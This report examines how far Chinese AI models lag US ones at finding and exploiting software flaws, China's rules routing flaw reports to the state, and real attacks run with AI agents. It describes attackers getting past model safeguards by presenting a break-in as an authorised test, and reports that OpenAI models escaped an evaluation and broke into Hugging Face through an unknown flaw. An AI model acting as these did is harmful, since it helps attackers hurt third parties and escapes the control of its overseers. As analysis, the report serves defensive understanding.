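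The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone who collected Claude's answers would get plenty of programming and very few exploits. A model trained on those answers would do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did. Distillation would also explain why Kimi K3 was better than the GLM models at spotting IDORs, since reviewing code for mistakes is ordinary work that a filter would mostly allow.

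This is plausible, but Moonshot may not have trained its model much on exploits. GLM-5.2 was even weaker than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench until Z.ai gave it more post-training.

If filters keep exploits out of distilled data, GLM-5.3 probably didn't learn to write exploits from American models, though The Decoder doesn't draw this conclusion. The public Claude models would have provided few complete examples anyway, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 rarely produced a complete exploit in tests. Z.ai's own explanation therefore seems more plausible than the White House's for exploit writing, the ability that worries defenders most. Distillation may still have helped indirectly by making Chinese models better at programming.

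### What the tools around a model add

The harness, the software around a model, can greatly affect its results. Semgrep's own harness lists the places where a web application accepts requests and points the model at each one. In Semgrep's June IDOR test, GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 61% in this harness and 20% in what was apparently OpenAI's own coding tool.

The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 39% with only a simple harness and a prompt that suggested a search strategy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 28% to 37% depending on the model behind it. Neither setup pointed the models to the right places. When Semgrep's harness did, the American models scored higher than GLM-5.2.

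GPT-5.5's 41-point gain was nearly twice the 22-point difference between GLM-5.2 and the best result in the test. An attacker with good tools and a weaker model could plausibly beat a defender with a better model and no tools. But Semgrep never ran GLM-5.2 in its own harness, so the test doesn't show how much the Chinese model would gain. And if both sides build good tools, the gap between the models may well return.

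Weaker models may have more to gain from preparation. SRLabs, a security consultancy, asked Gemma 4, a small Google model that uses about 3.8 billion parameters at a time, to carry out a review. With one long prompt, the model gave incomplete results and lost track of its instructions. When SRLabs split the same work into six small tasks, with file paths and search commands, the model found three real flaws that far larger models had missed.

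This sort of help may be getting less important as models improve. PentesterLab (2026) describes how the security company Winfunc used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six vulnerabilities in NGINX, a widely used web server, and says the harness mattered much less than it had a few months earlier. In Semgrep's August results, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6% with only a guided prompt, which was higher than GPT-5.5's score in June with Semgrep's full harness.

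People have drawn stronger conclusions from the June test than it supports. Sivesind's headline was that GLM-5.2 had "matched Mythos", but Semgrep did not test Mythos. The test did not involve exploits, and Semgrep stresses that it ran the test only once, on one type of flaw. In August, GLM-5.2's score fell to 26.8% on what Semgrep describes as the same benchmark, a drop larger than its earlier lead over Claude Code.

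Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) then tested whether the models were reasoning or just recognising familiar patterns. Five models each scanned Semgrep's most difficult codebase, which has 27 known IDORs, five times. The models stopped reporting a flaw once the researchers patched it, but usually still found it when the researchers renamed the variables instead. The findings were therefore real, but the five models together found only 8 of the 27 flaws. Semgrep's own harness found two of the other 19.

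The models missed some surprisingly easy flaws. They found the flaw in the part of a program that lets users download files, which is a textbook example, but missed the same mistake in the part that lists documents. Better tools can direct a model to the right code, but they don't help much if the model doesn't recognise the flaw there.

### What could lengthen the lag?

The lag depends on how fast American developers move as well as on what slows Chinese ones. GLM-5.3 was a big improvement, but Z.ai stayed about four months behind by CAISI's measure. Governments and companies have three main ways to slow Chinese developers, and each affects a different part of their work.

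| Measure | Base training | Post-training | Running many agents at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export controls | Strong effect on larger models | Some effect | Strong effect in China, little elsewhere |
| Limits on distillation | Almost none | Main effect | None |
| Tighter security at leading labs | Blocks a shortcut | Blocks a shortcut | None |

#### Chips

Base training needs the most chips working together. A standard rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six times the parameters in use multiplied by the number of training tokens. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5.2, and GLM-5's 27 trillion tokens, that gives:

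6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (27 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ calculations

The final training run would take about 19 days on 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly the rate of a well-run Nvidia H100. Experiments and failed runs would add a lot to this, but a company with a fairly modest supply of chips could still train a model of this size. Export controls are more likely to delay much larger models. Pukar Hamal, who runs the software company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks both the most advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model.

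Post-training needs chips too, because the model has to generate every attempt. At 115 tokens a second, the speed Z.ai assumed for GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym, a two-hour attempt could produce about 830,000 tokens and earn a single reward. At Z.ai's public price for output, that costs about $3.60, so 100,000 attempts would cost around $360,000, plus the cost of input tokens. A large developer can afford this, and can spread the work over many separate machines, which makes a shortage of the best chips less of a problem. Controls would slow post-training, but they probably can't stop a company from improving a base model it already has.

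Developers also need chips to run their models for users. The Insider reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new users within days of Kimi K3's launch because it lacked computing power. Running models also costs money. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), expects growing use of agents to increase Z.ai's losses.

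A chip shortage could be an obstacle for a Chinese group that wants to search for flaws with thousands of agents. Repeated scans seem especially useful with open-weight models. In Semgrep's audit, GLM-5.2 found 14% of the flaws in an average scan and 22% over five scans, while Opus 4.8 only went from 14% to 15%. But the controls restrict chips in China, and anyone elsewhere can download GLM-5.3 and run it on rented American hardware.

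Restricted chips may also be reaching Chinese developers despite the controls. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. If he is right, the company needed foreign chips badly enough to go to some trouble, and succeeded in getting them.

#### Distillation

Limits on distillation affect post-training. The April memorandum promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American developers and to explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. A House bill would go further, requiring the government to identify the companies responsible within 180 days, publish a list of them, and consider export restrictions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill would allow but not require financial sanctions.

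American developers could also share information about fraudulent accounts, so that a network one company has caught can't simply move to another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began doing this in April, but uncertainty about antitrust law has limited the exchange. According to an article in Just Security, whose author's organisation has asked for official guidance on the question, narrow cooperation is probably already legal.

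It is hard to estimate how much time any of this would gain. Just Security supports sanctions but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer. If Z.ai really taught GLM-5.3 to write exploits in its own environments, the effect on that skill would probably be smallest. A developer cut off from Claude can also still learn from Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, whose outputs nobody can restrict. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American think tank IAPS, recommends that policy address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. That makes sense, because a company needs chips to train a better model on copied answers.

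#### Security at the leading labs

Anyone with a stolen copy of Mythos 5's weights could skip base training and post-training, and their lag would fall to zero. Stolen notes on training methods would be less useful but could still save months of experiments. Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax are accused of collecting answers through accounts, not stealing weights. Better security would therefore protect the current lag from a sudden collapse, but there is little reason to expect it to lengthen the lag.

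It also can't protect methods that Chinese developers develop and publish themselves. Z.ai has released its weights and its reinforcement learning software. Another developer can continue training GLM-5.3 on its own hacking exercises without access to anything an American company has tried to keep secret.

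## What happens to the flaws that Chinese systems find?

Chinese companies claim that their AI systems found several thousand unknown flaws in 2026, but little is publicly known about what happened to most of them. A finder normally tells the software's maker, who writes a patch. In China, a ministry also receives many of these reports within two days, often before a patch exists, and researchers have traced how the reports can reach the intelligence service from there. So even a Chinese system that is only fairly good at finding flaws could be very useful to the state's hackers. There is no public proof so far that the state has kept a flaw found by AI.

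### Who has to report a flaw

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists them as current. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains how the rules apply to each group.

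| Who learns of the flaw | Must they tell the industry ministry? | Other main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product's maker | Yes, within two days | Check and repair the flaw; warn suppliers and customers |
| A company that runs a network | Yes according to Chambers; Duan and Xie list no such duty | Check and repair the flaw promptly |
| Someone who finds a flaw in another company's product | Officially only encouraged | Publish nothing before the repair; tell nobody abroad except the maker |

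The two days start when the maker discovers the flaw or learns of it from someone else, according to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021). A maker that refuses to correct a breach of the rules can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), which is very little for a large company.

Finders mainly face limits on what they can publish. If they think the public needs a warning before the patch is ready, they must assess the risk with the maker and report to the two ministries, which then decide on publication. They may not exaggerate a flaw's danger or release tools made for attacks. During major national events, they need permission from the Ministry of Public Security to publish anything about a flaw.

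Article 9 forbids finders to send unpublished details to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers", as The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* quotes it. A Chinese researcher can therefore lawfully report a Windows flaw to Microsoft, but can't warn a foreign hospital or security company that uses Windows before Microsoft has dealt with the flaw.

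It is less clear whether finders must tell the Chinese state. Duan and Xie say the rules only encourage it. But *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the most detailed study of the system, concludes that finders apparently have to report flaws in other organisations' code too. It cites a report that Chinese regulators suspended Alibaba Cloud for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, which is free software from the Apache Software Foundation.

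They also say the duty to report covers the products a company uses, not only those it sells. On that reading, a Chinese AI developer that runs its own services on Linux would have to report any Linux flaw its model found, whereas Duan and Xie's reading would let it choose whether to report. Few developers would want to risk not reporting after what happened to Alibaba.

These duties do not depend on which model found the flaw. Someone in Germany who finds a flaw with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has no duties to the Chinese ministry, while a researcher in Beijing has the same duties whether the model is Chinese or American. Z.ai's paid service is a partial exception, since its foreign users send their code to a Chinese company. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, notes that Chinese law compels organisations to support the state's security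 aims.

### How a report can reach the intelligence service

Cary and Del Rosso traced the route from regulations, membership lists and the databases' own websites. It has three steps:

1. The maker files the flaw on the industry ministry's platform, which does not publish it.
2. The ministry passes it to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team. The rules require this but Cary and Del Rosso do not say how quickly it happens.
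3. CNCERT shares flaws from its own database with partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect customers.

The partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another partner, Beijing Topsec, is a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. A third is a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defence.

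There is also a more direct route, because the rules encourage finders to file with four databases, including one at the China Information Security Assessment Center. Kozy (2022), a former FBI and CrowdStrike analyst, identified that centre as the 13th Bureau itself in evidence to a commission of the US Congress (*Adam Kozy Testimony*).

The 13th Bureau's database had 151 partner companies in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and supply at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the requirements for all tiers add up to at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones, from at least 1,190 researchers. These totals are quotas, so they don't show how many flaws the companies handed over or how many of those were new.

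The best evidence that the intelligence service used such flaws comes from before the 2021 rules. In 2017 Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the 13th Bureau's database had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while hackers used them. The database's monthly reports stop in November 2017, the month the study came out. *China's Offensive Cyber Ecosystem* (2024) reproduces messages in which the head of i-SOON, a Chinese hacking contractor, discusses whether the company could get flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

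### What this evidence leaves open

Beijing gives a defensive reason for the rules. According to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021), they are meant to standardise how people find, report, repair and publish flaws. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* adds that officials wanted quick repairs partly because foreign adversaries could use the same flaws against China. This explanation has some support in practice, since the industry ministry has a team that helps companies repair flaws in mobile apps, and the ban on publishing flaws before a patch resembles good practice elsewhere.

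A ministry that receives a report of a flaw can press the maker to fix it while an intelligence officer copies the details. The available documents show who can see a report, but not what anyone did with it.

Cary and Del Rosso also found that CNCERT published only ten flaws in its public database for industrial control systems in 2022, down from a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020. They suggest that the ministry was not passing reports to makers, because makers would otherwise have released patches and the flaws would then have been published. But elsewhere in the study they attribute the decline to CNCERT's new practice of waiting for a patch before publishing. Researchers may also have stopped submitting flaws to a voluntary database once a compulsory one existed.

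The number of attacks is also a poor test of whether the state exploits these reports, because a rise and a fall can both be read as evidence that it does. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days in the rules' first year and considered the rules a likely cause. Recorded Future later counted 12 Chinese zero-days in 2023, five in 2024 and ten of the 104 found worldwide in the part of 2025 it covered. It says the decline since 2023 may mean that China is saving its best flaws for a crisis, but acknowledges that nobody sees every attack. Both explanations could be right for the years they cover.

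### What 360 says it found

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, one of China's largest security companies, has long regarded flaws as state assets. In 2017 he called them "a national strategic resource" in a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council. He also said they should stay in China. That year the government stopped Chinese researchers from attending foreign hacking contests. It also started contests for software that finds, exploits and patches flaws automatically. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* reports that a team from the military's National University of Defense Technology won the first one. Official interest in automated discovery is therefore older than today's language models.

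In early 2026, 360 announced that a system of cooperating AI agents had found nearly 1,000 flaws. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that more than 50 were high-severity, in products including Windows, Microsoft Office and Android. 360 won that year's revived Tianfu Cup and says the system contributed to about half of the flaws the company identified there. That contribution could range from finding a flaw unaided to sorting through files for a human expert.

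Outsiders can check very few of these flaws. 360 says its agent took minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that everyone else had missed for about eight years. The company also claims to have found a flaw in the Windows kernel, CVE-2026-24293, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding it.

SecurityWeek takes this as a reason to doubt 360's claims, and it may be right. But Microsoft credits the people who report a flaw to it, so the credit can't show whether 360 also found this one. Separate teams sometimes find the same flaw, and if 360 found it and told only the Chinese government, Microsoft would have had no reason to mention the company. There is no evidence that this happened.

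Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, examined the announcements in April. He thinks 360's abilities are significant but do not appear to match the reasoning Anthropic describes for Mythos Preview. He compares the system to Google's Big Sleep, an AI tool that speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws without doing the whole job alone. If he is right, 360's system still needs human experts between the stages, while Mythos Preview went from a short request to a finished exploit without help.

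Benincasa worries more about what happens after flaws are found. Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* quotes his view that better discovery in China can "translate more directly into offensive use", because companies and the state work so closely. He thinks 360's announcements show that the underlying technology is maturing, even if the company has overstated some of its claims. 360 did not respond to requests for comment.

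In June 360 presented a newer system, Tulongfeng. Zhou called it the Chinese Mythos and described it as a weapon that others must not be the only ones to hold. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (2026) gives the company's count as 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese government had reportedly confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest may also be real, since checking a flaw takes time and the government may have looked at only some of them.

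The figure of 105 is more informative about where the flaws went. If 360's account is true, government staff examined at least that many closely enough to confirm them. The company did not say how many flaws the makers had confirmed or repaired.

Other Chinese companies are building similar systems. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026), published two days after the Mythos Preview announcement, describes an automated platform that also uses several AI agents. Thirty-three is far fewer than 360's totals, but totals that nobody outside the company has checked are a poor guide to ability.

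### Z.ai's public ledger

Z.ai has been more open than 360. With GLM-5.3 it launched a website that tracks flaws. On 18 August, noze recorded that the site listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. Some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel, and some of the code was about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

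Other organisations submitted most of the entries, although Z.ai presents these as flaws that its GLM models found. Clouditera Security submitted 1,364, or 56%. Tsinghua University's NASP laboratory submitted 325, a laboratory at Nankai University 212 and the security company NSFocus 205. According to noze, these numbers reflect a disclosure programme rather than a model. They are weak evidence of how many flaws GLM-5.3 would find without experts to choose targets and discard false alarms.

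Only 53 of the flaws were public on 18 August. The other 2,383 were under embargo, so the ledger listed them without details. This is not suspicious in itself, because the ledger was four days old and makers need time to fix flaws.

It is not publicly known how many of the 2,436 flaws had been reported to the projects' maintainers by then, or how many the maintainers had fixed. An embargo normally protects users while the maintainers write a patch, but the published totals don't confirm that Z.ai or its partners had told them about all 2,383 flaws under embargo. The totals also don't include the number of flaws fixed, and a flaw can be public without a patch.

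It is also not known whether the Chinese state learned of the flaws first. If the duty to report applies to finders, the ministry should have received a report of every flaw within two days; otherwise, each contributor could decide whether to report. Recorded Future names at least one contributor, NSFocus, among the companies that give vulnerabilities directly to the government. That doesn't show that NSFocus handed over these 205, but it would be surprising if it had withheld all of them.

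Anthropic (2026) keeps a comparable record that includes repairs. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws (12%) had been patched. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic.

| Finder | Flaws claimed | Outside confirmation | Known repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
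| 360, spring 2026 | About 1,000 | Microsoft credits others with one of them | No public count |
| 360's Tulongfeng, June | 3,432 | 105 by the Chinese government, according to 360 | No public count |
| Z.ai and partners, August | 2,436 | 53 public | No public count |
| Anthropic, November | 5,087 | 733 public identifiers issued | 629 |

The identifiers are entries in public catalogues, and a single flaw can have two, so fewer than 733 of the flaws Anthropic found have one. Even so, Anthropic's figures are the only ones here that let an outsider estimate how many of the flaws found have been fixed.

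Anthropic knows of more than 4,000 flaws that may still be open. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, warned in 2021 that compulsory reporting would create a pool of unpatched flaws for other governments to steal. She was talking about ministries, but a private company with a long list of open flaws is a target for the same reason.

### American agencies keep flaws too

American law does not require private researchers to report flaws to the government. Researchers mostly tell the maker, for money or recognition, and the government learns what they choose to share. When a federal agency knows of a flaw that the maker does not, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for intelligence work. The White House published the rules in 2017. Recorded Future says the process is designed to be transparent and generally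 favours disclosure.

The government does not publish how many flaws it keeps, so outsiders have to trust that officials follow this preference. Keeping a flaw secret can also do serious harm. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using an exploit reportedly stolen from the National Security Agency, which had kept the underlying Windows flaw secret. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited the attack when he argued against governments stockpiling flaws.

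The two countries therefore differ mainly in how they obtain flaws. An American agency has to find a flaw itself, buy it or get it from someone who volunteers it. The Chinese state can also collect flaws that companies would rather have shared only with the maker. Insurance Journal reported in April that the US government was moving to give federal agencies a version of Mythos. If those agencies use the model to search for flaws, they could report what they find to makers or stockpile it, and the public would see only the reported flaws.

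### How a weaker model could supply more usable flaws

A government that wants to break into computers needs flaws that nobody has patched yet. How many it has at any moment depends on how many it receives and how long each one lasts:

usable flaws = exploitable flaws received per year × average years until the patch

Suppose that Chinese systems find 300 exploitable flaws a year, an invented figure. The makers learn of each one on the first day and patch it on the 90th, and the intelligence service sees it on the second. The service then has 88 days with each flaw:

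300 × 88/365 ≈ 72 usable flaws at any time

This example assumes that nobody hides flaws from makers. If the state did hide the 300 flaws found each year, and each stayed usable for two years, it would have 600 at any one time. A better American model might find 3,000 a year, but an American agency would gain none of them if every report went only to makers.

A state with its own experts could also use the weaker model to find flaws, then write the exploits itself. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but rarely turned them into working exploits, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to it at hacking overall. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* argues that China depends on a relatively small pool of elite civilian hackers to find flaws. AI could relieve that shortage, although somebody would still have to choose the useful flaws from thousands of reports. In 2019 one of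 the industry ministry's institutes paid a company for a system that could do part of this work by automatically checking reported flaws and scoring their severity.

The main weakness of the argument is that flaws found by a weaker model stay useful for less time when defenders have better models. A flaw that is easy enough for GLM-5.2 to find is probably easy for Mythos Preview too. If an American defender finds and reports it, the flaw loses most of its value to China once users install the patch. If flaws stayed hidden for six months on average instead of two years, the 600 hidden flaws in the example would fall to 150. The Windows flaw that 360 claimed to have found may be a small example of this, because even if 360 did find it, researchers from Taiwan and South Korea found it too.

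A weaker model would therefore be most useful against software that the best models rarely examine, such as old network equipment or specialised industrial programs. Widely used open-source projects, which make up Z.ai's ledger, are a poorer source of flaws that stay secret, because Anthropic and others are searching the same kind of code.

Flaws that American systems find may also reach the Chinese ministry, so the contrast between the two countries is less clear than the example suggests. The rules apply to companies that do business in China, according to Cary and Del Rosso, and Project Glasswing's partners include Apple and Microsoft. If Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a product that Apple sells in China, Apple would have two days under the rules to report it to the ministry. It is unclear how strictly foreign companies comply, but those that do would give the Chinese state early notice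 of flaws that an American model found.

### How outsiders could find out

Z.ai could provide the simplest evidence by publishing the date each flaw went to its maker and the date, if any, it went to a ministry. Maintainers of the 269 projects could check the first date against when they received the report. A flaw that had been on the ledger for weeks before its maintainer heard of it would be a bad sign. For 360, a useful check would be to compare the flaws it claims to have found with those that makers credit it with finding.

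When a flaw on the ledger becomes public, investigators could also search old records for signs that someone had already used it in an attack. One such case could be a coincidence, because other hackers may have found the same flaw. Several cases would be strong evidence that attackers were getting flaws from the reports, if Chinese state groups carried out all the attacks and each came after a Chinese finder had the flaw. Finding no cases would be weaker evidence that they were not, since a government may save its flaws for later or use them without anyone noticing.

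Recorded Future's method from 2017 would also work here. If critical flaws stay under embargo much longer than minor ones, and harder repairs don't explain the difference, somebody may be holding them back. If Z.ai told the makers by launch day and gives them the same 90 days as Anthropic does, details of the flaws it listed at launch should start to become public by 12 November.

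## Have such models been used in real attacks?

Attackers have used AI models in real break-ins since at least September 2025, and in several cases the AI did most of the work. When investigators could identify the model used in a successful attack, it was usually Claude, a closed American model. By mid-November 2026, there was no confirmed public case of an attacker breaking in with an open-weight model run on their own machines, or of a criminal or spy using a model as capable as Mythos Preview. That may be partly because such cases are hard to detect.

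### Break-ins with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

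Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote and ran exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to attack, when to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. But Claude also reported passwords as working when they didn't and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

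Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes. Anthropic's report describes the group as well-resourced and professional but does not include the evidence linking it to the Chinese state.

All this happened almost seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The attackers mostly used free, widely available security tools. Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, even though it involved about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers use. The campaign stood out because the attackers had an AI agent coordinate the steps. A model may therefore be very useful to attackers without being exceptionally good at writing exploits.

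Other groups have since worked in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026:

- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI automated much of the work, from phishing to data theft, while people chose the targets. Anthropic based the attribution on the group's methods and targets, and says it is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group.
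- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking that used the Fable or Mythos models. It also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

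Outside Anthropic's reports, Trend Micro found that one group used an AI agent to help compromise six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a suspected criminal whose agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

### The attack on Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported what it called the first end-to-end autonomous cyberattack on a government. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the findings, the attackers' AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records over four days in early July. The attackers then targeted a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack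 on a Government*, the agents worked in 12 waves, with up to eight running at once.

Dream did not name the victim, but a source told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan. A day after Dream's report, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) says the country's cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on 20 July, about two weeks after the attack Dream describes.

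The ministry's account makes the attack sound less autonomous than Dream's does. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* reports that the ministry described a mixture of manual hacking and AI agents. Dream and the ministry may have seen different parts of the same operation, since Dream had the AI agents' working files and the ministry had evidence from the agencies under attack. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders can't determine whether that explains the difference. Cris Thomas of Semgrep told Reuters that there was "still a human in there somewhere", if only to choose the target.

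The link to China is also uncertain. Dream found internal messages in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and thought a connection to China highly probable, but it did not name a group or government. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. The language is a clue about the operators, but it can't show whether they worked for the state.

The evidence doesn't show that this attack on a government used open AI models, though many people have assumed it did. The open-source parts were Hermes and OpenClaw, two programs that let a language model carry out long tasks. Dream could not determine which model the attackers had connected to them. TechRadar wrote that the attackers had used eight open-source models, apparently mistaking the eight agents for models.

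The break-in happened before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so the attackers could not have used the public version of either model. GLM-5.2 had been available to download for about two weeks at the time of the break-in. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the break-in as an authorised test, so they had probably not removed its refusal training. This is consistent with a closed model or an unmodified open-weight one.

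### Attackers who used Chinese or local models

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, uncovered a case with firmer evidence about which model the attacker used. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that the attacker ran the Hermes agent mainly with DeepSeek, also used Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, and tried Western tools only briefly. The attacker sent instructions by phone message, and the agent then picked targets, found public exploits for known flaws and attacked without further help.

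None of the autonomous attacks succeeded. In one session the agent identified 84 servers running a vulnerable product, but only one looked open to attack, and the exploit failed because that server lacked the setting it required. The attacker also tried to break into more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times, each time through the same known flaw in Citrix equipment.

The agent's failures do not prove that it was worse than its owner, who succeeded in three of 460 attempts, or about 0.65%. At that rate, an equally good agent would need about 150 attempts, on average, for one success. It is unclear whether the attacker had downloaded DeepSeek or used it online. The case is also not evidence that anyone attacked with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, because Z.ai and Moonshot have released several models under the GLM and Kimi names.

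In November, Google came closest to finding a downloaded model used in a real attack. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, found on an attacker's server, that turned newly released patches for web applications into working attacks and launched them. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement, though a person still had to build the system. Judging by the victims, the attacker seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the files were in Russian, which suggests a Russian-speaking operator but doesn't show that a government was involved.

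The system was connected to several leading models and several "local" ones, which run on a user's own hardware. The server also held data stolen from victims. But Google's findings, as reported, don't show which model wrote the successful exploits or whether the stolen data came from exploit_agent's attacks.

Ready-made attack software has spread more widely than any of these individual systems. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing, against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors since at least August. As with Hermes and OpenClaw, investigators can't infer which model is behind the tool from the fact that it is open.

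### Have attackers used zero-days that AI found?

Most of these attacks relied on stolen passwords and known flaws, but a few went beyond these methods. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it widely against a popular system administration tool. The exploit let them skip the second login check, though they still needed a valid password.

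Google was highly confident that AI had helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained long teaching-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are typical of language models. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also argues that models are particularly good at spotting this type of logic error. It doesn't think the attackers used its own model, Gemini, and according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*, it considers Mythos unlikely too.

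The planned attack may never have worked. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, which issued a patch, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the attack.

Another zero-day was used in successful attacks. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist broke into at least four of the websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software. Anthropic says the activist used Claude to develop and debug the exploit, but doesn't say whether Claude or the activist first noticed the flaw.

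Anthropic also found a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that had Claude search for flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. The group targeted about 50 organisations and broke into an education company and a retailer, among others. It also attacked government-owned equipment of the kinds it had exploits for, but Anthropic does not report that any of the zero-days worked there.

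The clearest case of an AI finding a zero-day and using it outside a test had no human attacker. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation in July and broke into Hugging Face. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that provided their only internet connection. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards for the test. Closed models could therefore find and exploit zero-days in real systems by the summer, but nobody has publicly shown a criminal or spy having a model do the same without human help.

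### Investigators see closed models best

Anthropic and Google can see what people ask their closed models to do, and they publish reports on the misuse they find. Google, for example, saw a North Korean group send thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how Claude was used, so its reports are bound to make Claude look more common in attacks than it is.

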